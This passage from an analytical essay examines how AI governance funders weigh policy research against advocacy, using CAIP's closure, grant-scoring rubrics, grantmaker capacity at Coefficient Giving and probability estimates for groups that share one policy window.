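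Having three researchers for every advocate is not necessarily a mistake. Several advocacy groups, including groups in other countries, can use the same piece of research, and some researchers later become government advisers. However, Green-Lowe argues that support staff are most useful when they have many people to support, so a building site with two carpenters does not need six surveyors. A funder needs to know whether the next advocate would achieve more than the next researcher, which can't be determined from the ratio.

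*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, supports Green-Lowe's side with a count of legislators. Forty members of Congress had publicly discussed highly capable general AI or the loss of control over it, up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three had reached level 3 on the essay's scale of political will. The essay says the number discussing these topics has doubled roughly every five and a half months, which seems too fast, because growth from about five members to 40 takes only three doublings, or about one a year. The small number of committed legislators is better evidence that officials lack conviction than that they lack research, but it does not show that paid advocates would convince them.

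### The funders' side

Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in this argument, since the first post in the series asked readers to give money to CAIP. However, Green-Lowe sent all five funders drafts of the posts about them and corrected factual errors that they found. Tristan Williams, another CAIP staff member, wrote a more self-critical account, *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*. Williams had assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but after talking to people who knew them, concluded that CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more than expected. It had hired too quickly and put people in the wrong jobs. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early.

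Williams says "we don't really know" whether CAIP had any effect. Congressional offices accepted its changes to three draft bills, but none passed. Williams describes CAIP as built for future impact, with relationships that would have been useful at a critical moment. Such a moment came about a year after it closed, and compulsory audits were a central part of the FRONTIER Act. This does not prove that the funders were wrong, because the bill's sponsors included audits without CAIP's help, and CAIP might have either strengthened the bill or divided its supporters.

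The funders did support some advocacy. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, Open Philanthropy made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Carson runs. 501(c)(4) is the American tax category for non-profits that may make lobbying their main work. Gifts to these groups are not tax-deductible, and charitable foundations face limits on supporting them, so money for them is scarcer than money for research.

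Funders also worry that lobbying can do harm. A bad research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it, while clumsy lobbying can make an issue partisan or lock in a bad law. Williams accepts that this risk justifies a higher standard for advocacy, but thinks the current standard is too high because AI is becoming a political issue whether or not safety groups take part.

Some funders have criteria. Open Philanthropy published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including an applicant's theory of change, track record and strategic judgement, but said it weighed them as a whole. The Long-Term Future Fund gives each application to one fund manager, who scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores, and the fund pays if the average is high enough. By the time Green-Lowe wrote, the required average had risen from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9. Averaging reduces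 the effect of one manager's mood, but it would not remove an unexamined doubt about lobbying that all the managers shared.

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that published targets would tempt groups to chase them, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and that nobody objects when restaurants clean their kitchens to please an inspector. The comparison is weak because a clean kitchen is what the inspector wants, while a meeting is only useful if an official later does something different. Still, the risk is a reason to check some scores in detail, not to keep the criteria vague.

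Readers of the fundraising post also disagreed about how to interpret the refusals. One warned that large funders often have private information and good reasons not to publish it, so a group that all of them have declined is probably a worse bet than it looks. This is sensible advice for a small donor, but several refusals may reflect the same opinion. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted mostly deferring to people in Washington, and other funders may have asked the same people.

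### What a rubric can and cannot do

Green-Lowe does not want funders to obey a points total. They could overrule it, provided they wrote down why. An invented example shows what they would gain. Two funders give a research group and an advocacy group the same scores out of five, but weight the criteria differently:

| Criterion | Research group | Advocacy group | Funder A's weight | Funder B's weight |
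|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to officials | 1 | 5 | 40% | 20% |
| Quality of analysis | 5 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Usable bill text | 2 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| Low risk of doing harm | 5 | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| **Total, funder A** | **2.8** | **3.6** | | |
| **Total, funder B** | **3.6** | **3.0** | | |

Funder A backs the advocates and funder B backs the researchers. The table shows that B chooses the researchers because it fears doing harm. The advocates can dispute their risk score of 2 or choose not to apply to B.

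The table doesn't show whose weights are better. The counties that funded homelessness services could count the flats a year later and change the rubric if it had favoured the wrong programmes. A funder of AI advocacy would need to see what happened to dozens of groups during policy windows, and there have been very few windows. Green-Lowe acknowledges that funders get little feedback in AI governance, and treats this as a reason to write the criteria down. A rubric would make a funder's decisions more consistent, but it could still favour the wrong groups.

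The same lack of feedback is a problem for Teles and Schmitt, because evaluators need feedback to develop good judgement. Someone who has worked in Congress for 20 years has seen hundreds of bills pass or fail, and can probably tell whether a group's contacts are as good as it says. Nobody has comparable experience of AI crises. Green-Lowe's demand for political experience is therefore more convincing than the demand for points. Teles and Schmitt would presumably support the demand for experience, since they want evaluators with a deep knowledge of politics.

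A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested comparing all projects by the number of "micro-dooms" they prevented, where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that reduced the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100 of them. The manager later decided such estimates were too difficult. Green-Lowe thinks even a rough order of magnitude would help. But no one can check the estimates, and a funder could easily adjust one to match a decision already made.

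Funders can get quicker feedback on smaller questions. Two grantmakers could score the same applications separately, and if they often disagreed, the criteria would need clearer definitions. Longview says it includes numerical predictions when it recommends a grant. Suppose a funder predicted a 70% chance that each of 40 groups would find a sponsor for its bill within a year, and only 16 did. The funder would learn that its staff were much too optimistic, but not how much a sponsor helps in a crisis.

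### How grantmaking changed in 2026

Julian Hazell worked on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years and left in 2026. Hazell roughly estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate AI safety grants. Besides accepting or rejecting applications, they may ask a group to change its budget or make the second half of a grant depend on a milestone. In "active" grantmaking, they decide what the field lacks and look for someone to start it. About a third of Hazell's time went to other work, such as advising grantees and writing strategy memos.

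Hazell regularly saw applications that probably deserved money fail or wait too long because nobody had time to study them. A refusal may therefore be weak evidence about the applicant's quality. As evidence that grantmaking works, Hazell cites a 2019 grant of $250,000 to a small training programme for AI safety researchers, which now takes around 100 people at a time. Hazell chose this example because it succeeded, and the results of research training are easier to see than those of lobbying. Hazell says many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish.

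Coefficient Giving made a similar case in May 2026 in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants that year from Good Ventures, its main funding partner, and said a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. It had moved staff towards creating new organisations and, to free their time, had closed a request for proposals. It bases its claim to good judgement on the hundreds of AI grants its staff have made since 2015 and their private information about the results.

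Some readers doubted that a shortage of staff was the real problem. One, who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some groups wanted money from other funders, some of their extra plans fell below Coefficient Giving's standard, and others were still waiting for a review. Another reader wanted a public account of what had gone wrong with Coefficient Giving's earlier grant to OpenAI. Reviews like that would show better than a rubric whether the staff had learned from experience.

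A rubric for applicants also matters less once a funder invents the projects itself. Outsiders would then need to know which gaps the staff considered, why they chose one over another, and how they picked the founder. *What's wrong with grantmaking* lists questions funders ask about an applicant, such as how competent they are and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. Those questions favour people whom grantmakers' friends already know. Scoring the project separately from the person would at least show when a funder had rejected a good idea because of who proposed it.

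### Many bets on one crisis

Teles and Schmitt expect a funder with many grants to be less at the mercy of luck. This is true if the grants succeed or fail for different reasons. In the invented example at the start, a prepared group had a 16.4% chance of a win within five years, because a window had a 41% chance of opening and the group then had a 40% chance of using it. Suppose that a funder supports 20 such groups. If each waits for its own separate window, the chance of at least one win is:

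1 − 0.836²⁰ = 0.97, or 97%

If all 20 wait for the same AI crisis, the chance is:

0.41 × (1 − 0.6²⁰) = 0.41, or 41%

Supporting 200 groups would not raise the chance of at least one win above 41%, because there is a 59% chance that the crisis never comes. This figure is too high, because it assumes that the groups' chances are independent once the window opens. In 2026 one president's opposition to binding rules affected every group that wanted a law. Suppose that half of all windows open under a hostile government, when no group can win, and that in the other half each group has an 80% chance. Each group's average chance once a window opens is still 40%, but the chance of at least one win falls to about 20%.

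The expected number of wins is 3.3 in all three cases, so a funder who valued every win equally would have no preference among them. But if the 20 groups want much the same federal law, the first win is worth far more than the others. The shared crisis also undermines the evaluation that Teles and Schmitt recommend, because if none of the 20 groups wins, the funder cannot count 20 separate failures and conclude that its staff choose badly.

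Splitting the money between two independent windows, with ten groups waiting for each, would raise the chance of at least one win from 41% to about 65%. A funder therefore has to ask what each group's success depends on, because groups with different names and tactics may depend on the same window. Teles and Schmitt recommend spreading bets across scenarios and levels of government as well as organisations. In AI governance this could mean supporting state bills, work in other countries, and modest federal measures that need no crisis. California passed SB 53 without a disaster, while Congress did nothing comparable.

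A funder should also back groups that could work with either party. A reader of lukeprog's 2024 post about Open Philanthropy's grants suspected that Good Ventures would not fund right-of-centre policy work, mainly because lukeprog did not say that it would. That is weak evidence, but if the reader is right, other donors could add more by supporting conservative groups than by giving to organisations that Good Ventures already funds.

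Active grantmaking could make a funder's grants more alike, because the same few people choose the problem, the project and the founder. They could counter this by setting aside part of the budget for proposals that do not fit their strategy. A group in a state capital might then get a grant ahead of a third Washington group promoting the same draft bill as the first two, even if the Washington group scored higher on every criterion.
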